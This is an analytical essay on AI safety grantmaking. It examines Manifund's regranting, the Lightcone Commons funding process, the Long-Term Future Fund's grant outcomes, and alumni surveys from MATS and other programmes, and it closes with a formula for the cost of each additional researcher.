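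Today's donors share a different financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that the field's established donors, and not only the staff of AI companies, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A fall in share prices would not bring demands to return old grants, but it could leave many people in Kettnaker's position at the same time.

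### What Manifund's regrantors fund

By July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* showed $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, made by 22 regrantors since 2023. The average grant was about $15,000. The public dashboard gives the title, amount and regrantor for all 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Sorted by title, with some help from the short descriptions of the larger projects, they look like this:

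| What the title names | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation or established team, other than a training body | 24 | $760,000 | 38% |
| A research project or research tool | 50 | $470,000 | 24% |
| Film, video, journalism or public explainers | 23 | $286,000 | 14% |
| Training, fellowships, recruitment or local groups | 15 | $253,000 | 13% |
| Other, including philanthropic advice, animals and forecasting | 19 | $93,000 | 5% |
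| Career support | 2 | $70,000 | 4% |
| One person's time on a particular task | 5 | $41,000 | 2% |
| Travel and conference presentations | 8 | $11,000 | 1% |

Another reader might classify a few of these grants differently, but not enough to change the overall picture. Only two grants have career support in their titles, one for $38,000 and the other for $32,000, and Becker made both. Adding grants that paid people for a few months of work on a set task or to attend conferences brings the total to $122,000, or about 6% of the money. FTX's regrantors had put nearly a fifth of their grants, by number, into talent development and career transitions.

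Counting grants to individuals by title gives too low a number, since most research grants pay for somebody's time. The $40,000 for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" may well cover one researcher's living costs. More money reached newcomers through training organizations. Apart Research, which helps people from more than 26 countries produce their first AI safety publications, received $115,000, and a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk* received $70,000.

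Regranting might also bring people in by starting organisations that then hire them, but the 2025 cycle offers limited support for this. Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, together received $500,000, a quarter of all the money. Both were already known, and Ethan Perez, one of Forethought's backers, wrote that its work was already among the biggest influences on his own research. The groups that the dashboard describes as new or early-stage received about $167,000, of which $150,000 went to Lyptus Research in Sydney.

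Hobbhahn made one of the Lightcone grants, giving $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He noted that he had wanted to use the money for individuals working on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), but he thought Lightcone's venue was worth supporting anyway. He may have met few suitable people, or he may have lacked the time to look for them, since finding an unknown researcher takes much longer than funding a well-known organisation.

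Most grants were nonetheless small, as Manifund intended, and half were for about $6,000 or less. But ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for 43% of the money, and two regrantors, Nanda and Becker, gave away 40% of it. Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of grants. As at FTX, some people accept a budget and then have no time to spend it.

### Manifund's successes and the 53-fold return

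In its appeal for the next round, Manifund (2026) bases its case on six success stories. It defends this by saying that regranting is hits-based giving, in which a few large successes make up for many grants that achieve little.

Some regrants gave people a little money when they needed it. Becker gave Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when he received $25,000 to continue for six more. He built widely used tools for studying the inside of language models and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. These regrants worked like career grants, which suggests that the distinction between funding a person and funding a project is fairly arbitrary.

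The other stories are about the analysis outlet ChinaTalk ($38,000), a benchmark for dangerous knowledge in AI models ($190,000), Apollo Research ($335,000) and Timaeus ($143,000). Manifund admits that the Apollo grant is less exciting, since Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

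Timaeus carries most of the argument. It began as a six-month project on how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training, and four Manifund regrantors gave it its first money in August 2023. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation called Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this as if Timaeus were a startup and the regrantors had bought shares:

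- Timaeus gets credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
- It raised $599,700 in 2023, so its funding has grown about 53-fold.
- A stake of $143,000 that grew 53-fold would now be worth $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget to date. Manifund concludes that this one grant has justified the programme's cost.

Timaeus's 20% share of the credit is a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but acknowledges that another founder, Geoffrey Irving, may deserve much of the credit. The conclusion holds only if Timaeus's share is above roughly 14%.

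More seriously, the calculation leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was a fifth, the sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have left the 2023 investors with about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The $143,000 would then be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the budget. If Timaeus sold only a tenth each year, the stake would be worth $5.6 million, barely enough to cover the budget.

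Either way, the calculation measures how much money Timaeus attracted. An investor can sell shares after a company raises money at a high price, but the $160 million is a cost to Coefficient Giving, which hopes to get safety research in return. If Resolution produces little, Manifund's grant will have helped direct a great deal of money to the wrong place.

It is also unclear whether Timaeus would have failed without the regrantors. SFF gave it $455,000 later the same autumn. Manifund thinks its regrantors' public comments probably helped it get that grant, and they may have. But Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, described the benefit as being able to start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". A few months' head start for a group that became important is a very good use of $143,000. But the share calculation gives the regrantors credit for a quarter of everything the group went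 on to do, and the head start is worth much less than that.

Manifund also chose the six stories knowing the outcomes. It asked an AI system to rank its past grants in hindsight and used the first five and the eighth. The grants in those stories total about $741,000, roughly 14% of what Manifund has given away, and it has not published a similar account of the rest. Big enough hits can make up for the failures, but that defense depends on the valuation of the biggest hit, which is weak here. The case for regranting's speed is better, since Long, Bloom and Timaeus all got money sooner than a larger funder would probably have provided it.

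### How short of grantmakers is the field?

Manifund also presents regranting as a way around a shortage of good grantmakers. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. FTX's more than 100 regrantors together gave away $30 million in about four months.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that public pleas for help would draw thousands of applications from capable people who had no chance if, as a Coefficient Giving employee had earlier told him, grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, perhaps with six years of work experience. Coefficient Giving replied that generalist jobs often suited recent graduates and named four it had hired, though it could take only as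 many as its managers could supervise. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

Alexander's second objection was that he could name five organisations, including METR and the MATS fellowship, that could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF recruits people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same without more staff, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

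Coefficient Giving gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to beat the alternatives.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal.

Only the last two concern staff time, so they only partly answer Alexander. A longer queue is a good reason to hire, but a new grantmaker will not help an organisation that wants a different donor or falls below the funding bar.

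The rest of the reply was more convincing. Coefficient Giving expected most of the new staff time to go into working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes far more time per dollar granted than responding to applications. SFF's evaluators do almost none of this work. But this focus also makes the $30 million figure a poor measure of a new hire's value, because someone who spends the year finding one excellent founder could direct much less money than a colleague who renews large grants.

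Caleb Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head, thinks noticing what others have missed matters more than "evaluator hours", and regranting fits better with that view. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. A researcher who knows a brilliant, underfunded colleague can make one excellent grant without any training, but the argument weakens with each further grant as the researcher runs out of such colleagues.

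For the same reason, regranting cannot distribute much of the large sums. In Manifund's 2025 programme, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, about $154,000 each. Distributing $1 billion at that rate would take 6,500 regrantors, nearly six times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. Even with budgets of $1 million each, as at FTX, it would take 1,000. Under its own plan, Manifund would use $5 million to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try 20 others with $50,000 each. Regrantors working at this scale can find small projects early and refer the good ones to funders with more money.

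### Letting donors choose their evaluators

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons also relies on part-time experts, but the donor controls the money. It uses the S-Process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The "S" stands for simulation, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Each evaluator estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the donor can simulate the results of trusting one evaluator more and another less. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve evaluators, all working for one donor, Tallinn.

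Lightcone Commons opens this to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators rank projects, and donors rank evaluators, projects or both. A donor might fund projects from Alice's list until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, and then fund projects from both lists.

When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one donor with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000 and another with $1 million would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one. The larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Neither donor gains from what Manifund calls "funder chicken", which is waiting for the other to give first.

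Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. This included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants.

| | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2025 | Lightcone Commons, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regrantor, after a screen by staff | The regrantor, with Manifund's approval | The donor, usually by following evaluators |
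| Money | Over $100 million set aside, $31 million granted by mid-June | $2 million | $15–25 million expected |
| Time to a decision | Usually 72 hours | Payment in under a week when needed | About two months after the deadline |
| Who can see the reasons | Short public descriptions of grants | Everyone | Mostly donors and other evaluators |

The slowness matters for someone who has to answer a job offer within days, so Lightcone Commons lets donors give chosen "direct grantors" a budget they can spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors who spot good projects early can therefore spend the same money again. This is much closer to the investor's reward that Manifund wants than Manifund's calculations about Timaeus are, because another donor has to put up actual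 money.

The method still takes a lot of evaluators' time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) described an SFF round in which evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons asks for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each later round, but it lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. This reduces the workload, though every evaluator may consider an unusual application outside their field.

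Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors give on their advice, so someone who directs $2 million makes $40,000. The fee depends on how much donors trust an evaluator, not directly on how well the grants turn out. FTX's scheme, by contrast, tied part of the pay to a project's later progress.

### Friends, overlap and lone enthusiasts

Regranting relies largely on regrantors knowing the people they fund. Manifund wrote in 2025 that it would be more pleased if Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, funded people he had mentored at MATS than if he funded MATS itself, because the mentees have less money and visibility. A mentor has watched the person work for months and can judge them far better than a stranger reading an application. But the mentor also likes them, may want to work with them again, and looks good if they succeed.

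Manifund handles conflicts of interest through disclosure. Regrantors post their reasons publicly and sometimes note a conflict. Thomas Larsen did so on his $10,000 grant to Lightcone, and Lauren Mangla, who gave it $50,000, mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Outsiders can object, but only if they read the page, and researchers who might need a grant next year may be reluctant to comment publicly. The Future Fund screened for conflicts privately and did not publish its list of regrantors, which spared them constant lobbying but made favouritism harder for outsiders to detect.

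At Lightcone Commons, a few people hold several roles each. Habryka runs the platform, selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. He and Parikh managed the LTFF, which put about $2 million into the first round, and Parikh also directs another fund that contributed a similar amount. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on the LTFF's announcement approved of the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, much of the money is bound to go to friends and former colleagues of the people recommending it. The commenter thought this acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Unlike applicants, donors can protect themselves to some extent by reading competing evaluations, bringing their own evaluator or taking their money elsewhere.

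Duplicated effort is a smaller problem. Five regrantors funded Forethought, four gave Transluce $10,000 each, and four gave a total of $1,150 to a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep. Four assessments from scratch would have been too much work for a grant as small as the last one, but the regrantors probably didn't do that, since each could read what the others had written. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and the LTFF, so applicants don't have to write everything again. However, evaluators who read each other's notes before deciding are more likely to make the same mistake.

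Having many independent decision-makers creates the opposite risk, because one person's mistake is enough to get a bad project funded. Suppose any sensible regrantor has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular bad proposal. The chance that it gets funded is 10% if one regrantor considers it, but about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if ten consider it and each decides independently. Applicants who have been turned down can keep asking other regrantors until one agrees.

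Manifund regards this freedom as an advantage, because committees tend to reject odd ideas that later prove valuable, and a regrantor acting alone is clearly responsible for the result. Some regrantors do check whether other funders have already rejected a project. When Nanda gave $60,000 to the *Asterisk* fellowship, he explained that other funders had overlooked it rather than considered and rejected it. Regrantors are right to check this, but at present they often cannot tell whether a project has been overlooked or privately turned down by several funders. Large funders could help by sharing their reasons for declining.

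How much this matters depends on what the money is for. If a regrantor backs the wrong person for a three-month career change, the donor loses perhaps $30,000. But a clumsy political campaign or a risky biology project can harm people who had no part in the decision, so a second opinion is worth the delay. The Future Fund's staff could block such grants. They reported seeing few that looked harmful, and admitted that their caution may also have stopped some good ones. Lightcone Commons gives neither donors nor evaluators a veto over what others fund. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform, and a veto would let each camp block the other. The platform can refuse to handle a payment, but the donor can still send the money directly.

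## What became of the people who were funded?

In April 2024, 36 people who had just finished the ten-week MATS fellowship began a four-month extension. They worked more independently, saw less of their mentors, and had to find their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. This put them in a similar position to someone on a career transition grant.

According to MATS, nobody dropped out, and about three quarters published something, such as a conference paper, a blog post or a collection of code. About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 told MATS what they were doing. Of these, eleven were working full-time on AI safety. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs and three had no paid work. MATS gives two different figures for how many had found work at established organisations, which come to either one person or three.

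This programme's success rate therefore depends on the definition of success: 100% for finishing, 75% for publishing, 61% for working full-time on AI safety, and at most 17% for getting a job at an organisation.

Finishing the funded work shows that someone kept to a plan. Publishing gives employers something to inspect, although a blog post counts as much as a major paper. A paid job is stronger evidence, because an employer chose to pay this person when it could have hired someone else. Independent research on further grants is harder to interpret. Joseph Bloom did valuable work that way before he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, but other people are independent because nobody has hired them. A funder that counts all independent researchers as successes is also partly evaluating its own decisions, since it or one of a handful of similar funders decides whether their grants continue.

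### The LTFF's early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere checked in 2021 how the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out, after grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each one, he briefly searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged what he found against what the grant had seemed likely to achieve. He contacted only a few people. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation with 20% of the work.

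| Sempere's rating | Grants | Amount | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

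He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 rated grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Measured by money, the share was 41%. Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which he found intuitively disappointing, but didn't show how he had calculated it. His range fits if the total includes the five grants he didn't rate, since 11 of 28 is 39% and $325,750 of $998,650 is 33%. If he calculated it that way, the figure is too low, because it counts as failures five grants that he deliberately didn't judge.

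The six grants with very little information make a bigger difference. The 48% figure includes them as failures, which is how Sempere was at first inclined to see them. But when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that some people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The success rate is 65% (11 of 17) without the six, and 74% (17 of 23) if all six went well. So by Sempere's standard, between 48% and 74% of the grants succeeded. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the grants he knew least about were also the largest.

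None of these figures measures yield, the share of funded people who work in AI safety at some later date. A study grant can be "as successful as expected" if expectations were modest. Habryka, for example, did not have high expectations for the $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis. Many grants in these rounds also had nothing to do with changing careers.

Sempere published two evaluations in detail, and neither involves a career change. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he couldn't tell whether the views had produced any researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. By his own account, the grant kept the centre going until it could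 support itself, and the centre later moved its events online. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

Miles and Matyuhin were already doing the work they wanted money for. Sempere noticed that such people seemed to have done significantly better than the rest. That is discouraging for career transition grants, which pay people to do something new. But he gave no count, and 23 grants are too few to support more than an impression.

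He kept the other evaluations private because he thought most grantees had taken a reasonable risk and a bad public review could hurt them, especially if he had got it wrong. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few of them found it at least somewhat useful, but nobody else can check the ratings. He was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

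### What the funders have published

In 2023, a reader asked the LTFF what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in their subject several years later. The fund replied that it had published nothing on this, but that it was evaluating past grants, including upskilling grants in particular, and hoped to share data in a few months. It was trying to involve outside evaluators to reduce bias. Its own quick checks suggested that the grants often sped up people's progress, though not always in the area they had studied.

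The fund also said it had little long-term data because it had been making such grants for only a year or two. When readers pointed to the 2019 grant to Lummis, the fund clarified that it had been making them in large numbers for only a few years.

No results seem to have appeared before the LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026, although the fund had many grants to evaluate. It paid out 327 grants of all kinds, worth $12.16 million, between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees had asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants, but those requests didn't prevent it from publishing totals.

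The closure also removes one of the main reasons to finish the job. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on behalf of donors, had relied on its own evaluation of the LTFF. It explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't apply that evaluation to the successor fund, which has a new team and a different scope. That makes sense for deciding whose judgement to trust, but the careers of several hundred past grantees would still be useful evidence for anyone who makes the same kind of grant. BlueDot now makes more of these grants than the LTFF's successor is likely to.

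BlueDot reports no outcomes for its 84 career transition grants. It started making them only in 2026, so many grantees have probably not finished. It should soon have good data from their updates and final reports. The group is small enough that BlueDot could look up each person a year after their grant ended and publish the totals without naming anyone.

Coefficient Giving has funded individuals since 2020, so it has had much more time to see results. But its programme page has only four success stories, which it chose itself.

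Alexandra Souly's path was the most straightforward. She decided to leave Microsoft after taking a BlueDot course, and the grant paid for her master's degree and a summer of preparation. She then interned at a research centre in Berkeley, where she helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. She has since spent two years at the UK's AI Security Institute, where she now investigates whether leading models show signs of pursuing the wrong goals.

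Cecil Abungu was a constitutional lawyer. A grant in early 2020 gave him a year to move into AI governance, half of it at the Institute for Law and AI and half at a research centre in Cambridge. A second grant, in late 2021, supported a PhD at Cambridge, which he combines with work for a programme that helps Africans enter AI governance research. Coefficient Giving also funds that programme. His work may be as valuable as Souly's, but it is weaker evidence that anyone besides the original funder is willing to pay for what the grant produced.

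The stories show that these grants can lead to good careers, but not how often, because Coefficient Giving hasn't said how many other people it funded or what happened to them.

### MATS alumni, and the half who didn't reply

MATS has published much more than any of these funders. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% working or interning and 29% doing independent research.

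If the other 85 alumni were all doing something else, the true share would be about 36%:

- 78% of 72 is 56 people, and 56 of 157 is 36%.

If all 85 were doing alignment work, it would be about 90%:

- 56 plus 85 is 141, and 141 of 157 is 90%.

The same calculation gives a range of 22% to 76% for people working or interning at an organisation. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%. If the alumni who didn't reply were half as likely to be doing alignment work as those who did, the overall share would be 57%.

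The 49% also includes work other than permanent jobs, with respondents reporting anything from founding a company to doing a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. This suggests about a third of respondents had found a job through a competitive process since MATS, though others may have been hired without one.

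Publishing was more common, at 68%, but the most frequent kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Only one respondent was working on making AI systems more capable. MATS mentioned two more alumni who reported such work in September, too late to be included in the statistics.

Independent research suited some alumni but exhausted others. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met through MATS made it bearable. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Both may well be counted in the 78%.

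MATS's other records give some idea of how typical its survey respondents are. A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 53 respondents from two cohorts, including those who had gone on to the extension, and 39 of them (74%) had published something since MATS. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a separate record of fellows' papers, in which 113 of 148 people from the same cohorts (76%) had published. Respondents from these two cohorts therefore look fairly typical. For the cohort before that, though, all ten respondents had published, compared with 33 of 51 people in the record (65%).

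The comparison is rough, because the record covers several more months and may define a publication differently. Still, it makes the 36% figure hard to believe. It also suggests that alumni who have achieved less may stop answering over time.

The same record shows how much the timing of a follow-up matters. Only 12 of 87 fellows in the newest cohort had published after about six months, compared with 31 of the 33 who had finished an extension roughly a year and a half earlier. A funder that checks too early will mistake slow work for failure, and comparing a new programme with an old one at the same date is unfair to the new one.

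### The 80% figure

MATS now usually gives a figure of 80%, but what it covers has changed. When MATS advertised for fellows in autumn 2025, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its advertisement for summer 2026, it dropped the cut-off and referred to about 80% of alumni. In January 2026, its co-executive director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety". He immediately added that some were independent researchers with grants from Coefficient Giving or the LTFF, which most people would not call a permanent job.

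The cut-off matters because about three quarters of fellows now continue into an extension of at least six months. Many recent alumni are therefore still on the programme's funding, and MATS hasn't said how it counts them.

MATS hasn't said where the 80% comes from either. It could be the 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, but MATS's reported results don't confirm this. The table lists between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, while the summary below it gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists at least half of every cohort at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap a great deal or the responses were miscoded.

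The analysis treats the survey results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply, and the overview by MATS (2026) repeats the warning. If the 80% did come from 123 replies out of 446, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 94%. MATS may instead have looked up its alumni one by one, which would make the figure much more reliable, but it hasn't said so.

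### AI Safety Camp and ARENA

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an outside study, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which combined a survey with a search of participants' publications. Of the 24 people who answered the survey, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. But only about 10% of the roughly 249 participants replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, depending on what the others were doing.

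| Follow-up | Replies | Time since the programme | In AI safety, among those who replied | Possible range for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | Roughly six months to two years | 78% | 36–90% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 | About five months | 61% | 31–81% |
| AI Safety Camp | 24 of about 249 | Varied by camp | 71%, including side projects | 7–97% |

The publication search is more useful because it didn't depend on anyone replying. Arb Research looked up all 101 participants in three online camps that had ended long enough ago for later work to appear. Sixty-seven had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had a publication. Twenty-one had published for the first time after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Arb Research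 judged that eight had plausibly changed careers.

This method misses people who went into policy, operations or unpublished work at a company, and it counts people who published once and left. But its errors are visible, and a funder could copy the method with little effort.

Arb Research disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp and that the organisers commented on a draft. One of those directors, Gavin Leech, is the study's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. The organisers' own list of alumni jobs is harder to use because it mixes interns, visiting scholars and a contractor with employees and founders. Camp projects later raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants, with a median of $20,000 among those that got any, so some alumni also went on to live partly on grants.

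ARENA, a short course in the engineering skills needed for technical safety research, reports outcomes at the end of the course. In its sixth round, four participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time safety work, and 23 were applying or planning to apply. In the eighth round, six had confirmed full-time positions. These figures are much lower than those of MATS, but they measure something different, because most ARENA participants had barely had time to apply. Counting the 23 as successes would be as misleading as comparing the two programs directly.

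Even this much detail is rare. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 programmes, found that only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their results. It suggested that better-funded programmes tended to be less rigorous. AI Safety Camp has never had a grant from a major funder and runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

### Why grants may turn out differently

MATS and career transition grants differ in several ways that affect outcomes, so MATS's 78%, even lowered to account for non-response, is not a reliable estimate of how well the grants do.

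Kidd estimates that MATS accepts around 7% of people who complete its application. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF accepted 50% of applications, excluding plainly unsuitable ones. The applicants weren't the same, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants will usually have better results than a less selective one, even if it teaches its participants nothing.

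MATS also gives fellows much that a grant doesn't. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. 63% had met a research collaborator there. When asked in 2025 how MATS had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

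Money seems to have mattered less, since 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. A career transition grant, however, consists mostly of a stipend.

Some grantees could do better than MATS fellows, though. The median fellow is 27, and a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, while the experienced professionals BlueDot hopes to attract may need less supervision and be easier to employ. Kidd has noticed, as Sempere did with the LTFF's grantees, that people do much better if they arrive with relevant experience. But Kidd means research experience, which a mid-career professional may not have.

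The MATS extension is the closest available comparison, because its fellows worked mostly on their own and often lived on grants from the same funders. They had completed ten weeks of close mentoring and still had a research manager to talk to. Even so, three of the 18 who replied had no paid work five months later, and none of those known to have aimed for a safety job at a leading AI company had clearly got one. MATS attributed these failures to a lack of backup plans, gaps in skills and experience, and the difficulty of leaving a supervised programme. Newcomers who start on a grant without that mentoring would probably do worse.

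## How much would have happened without the grants, and at what cost?

A funder can get a high yield by choosing people who were going to enter the field anyway. BlueDot's rule that applicants must already be active makes sense if the aim is to avoid paying people who will give up. But someone who already spends their evenings replicating published safety experiments is also more likely than most to get into AI safety without a grant.

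The effect of a grant is the difference between what the person does with it and what they would have done without it. If 60 of 100 grantees work in AI safety two years later, and 40 of them would have done so without a grant, the grants brought in 20 people. A funder can count how many grantees work in the field but has to estimate how many would have been there anyway, and most of the available evidence comes from asking people who succeeded.

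### What people say about their own careers

In the 2023 survey by Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, 60% of respondents named a programme the team funded among their four main influences, and 82 of the 329 named a university group. The respondents worked at AI companies or the main technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, or were early in their careers and looked promising.

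The percentages would be the same whether the 82 came from a few hundred group members or from tens of thousands. To learn what the groups achieve, the team would also need to know how many members never entered the field and how many similar students entered it from universities without a group.

Even among people who stayed, an influence may have been important without being necessary. Each respondent could name four influences. If all four deserve equal credit, and everybody in the 60% named just one funded programme, the programmes get 15% of the credit. Some people named several programmes, so the share should be higher, but any such split is arbitrary because a person may have needed all four influences, or any one of them might have been enough.

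Marius Hobbhahn's path to founding Apollo Research shows how hard it is to tell what a grant changed. Someone gave him the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he then studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he did some safety research on the side with a grant from the LTFF. He joined MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was testing models for the problem that worried him most, and started Apollo, which Manifund's regrantors helped to fund. The LTFF, MATS and Manifund can each count him as a success. But he had been preparing for seven years before the LTFF funded him, so he would very likely have entered the field without the money, though it may have changed when he started and what he worked on.

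Some rejected applicants also find other ways into the field. Ryan Kidd applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, then joined the pilot of MATS, which he now helps to run. If either organisation had accepted him, it could now claim credit for his career, even though he could have entered the field without it.

MATS has asked its fellows more directly what they would have done otherwise. It reports that 24% of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 programme might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% might have done it with one. Another 21% might have worked at a technology company on something unrelated. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so the first two groups may overlap, but at least 24% thought they might have spent that winter on alignment research anyway.

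In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who thought the paper had a 70% chance of appearing anyway could honestly choose "possibly". When asked about timing, 14% said MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six.

These answers could be wrong in either direction. Grateful fellows may give the programme too much credit, and confident ones may underestimate how hard it would have been to work for months without pay or a mentor.

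### A formula for the cost of an additional worker

The cost depends on what the funder spends on each person, how many grantees end up in the field, how many would have done so anyway, and how many take a job that an equally able person would otherwise have filled.

Cost per additional worker = (grant + overhead) / ((p − p₀) × (1 − d))

Here p is the chance that a grantee is working in the field at some later date, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would be there without the grant. Displacement, d, is the share of additional entrants who take the place of another able candidate.

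Suppose a funder with no overhead makes 100 grants of $63,000, BlueDot's average, for a total of $6.3 million, and 60 of the grantees end up in the field. Apart from the grant size, these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Would have entered anyway, of 100 | Additional workers | Cost of each | Cost of each if half displace someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | $126,000 | $252,000 |
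| 40 | 20 | $315,000 | $630,000 |
| 50 | 10 | $630,000 | $1,260,000 |
| 55 | 5 | $1,260,000 | $2,520,000 |

The yield is 60% in every row, but the cost varies twentyfold. The cost also becomes more sensitive to errors as p₀ approaches p. An error of five percentage points barely changes the cost in the first row but can double it in the third.

A programme with a higher yield can be worse value. Suppose one funder picks only the strongest applicants, of whom 90% enter the field and 80% would have entered anyway. It pays $630,000 for each additional worker. Another funder picks less obvious candidates, of whom 30% enter and 5% would have entered anyway, and pays $252,000 for each additional worker. The first funder's yield is three times as high, but it pays 2.5 times as much for each worker it adds. Its recruits may be better researchers, which could justify the price.

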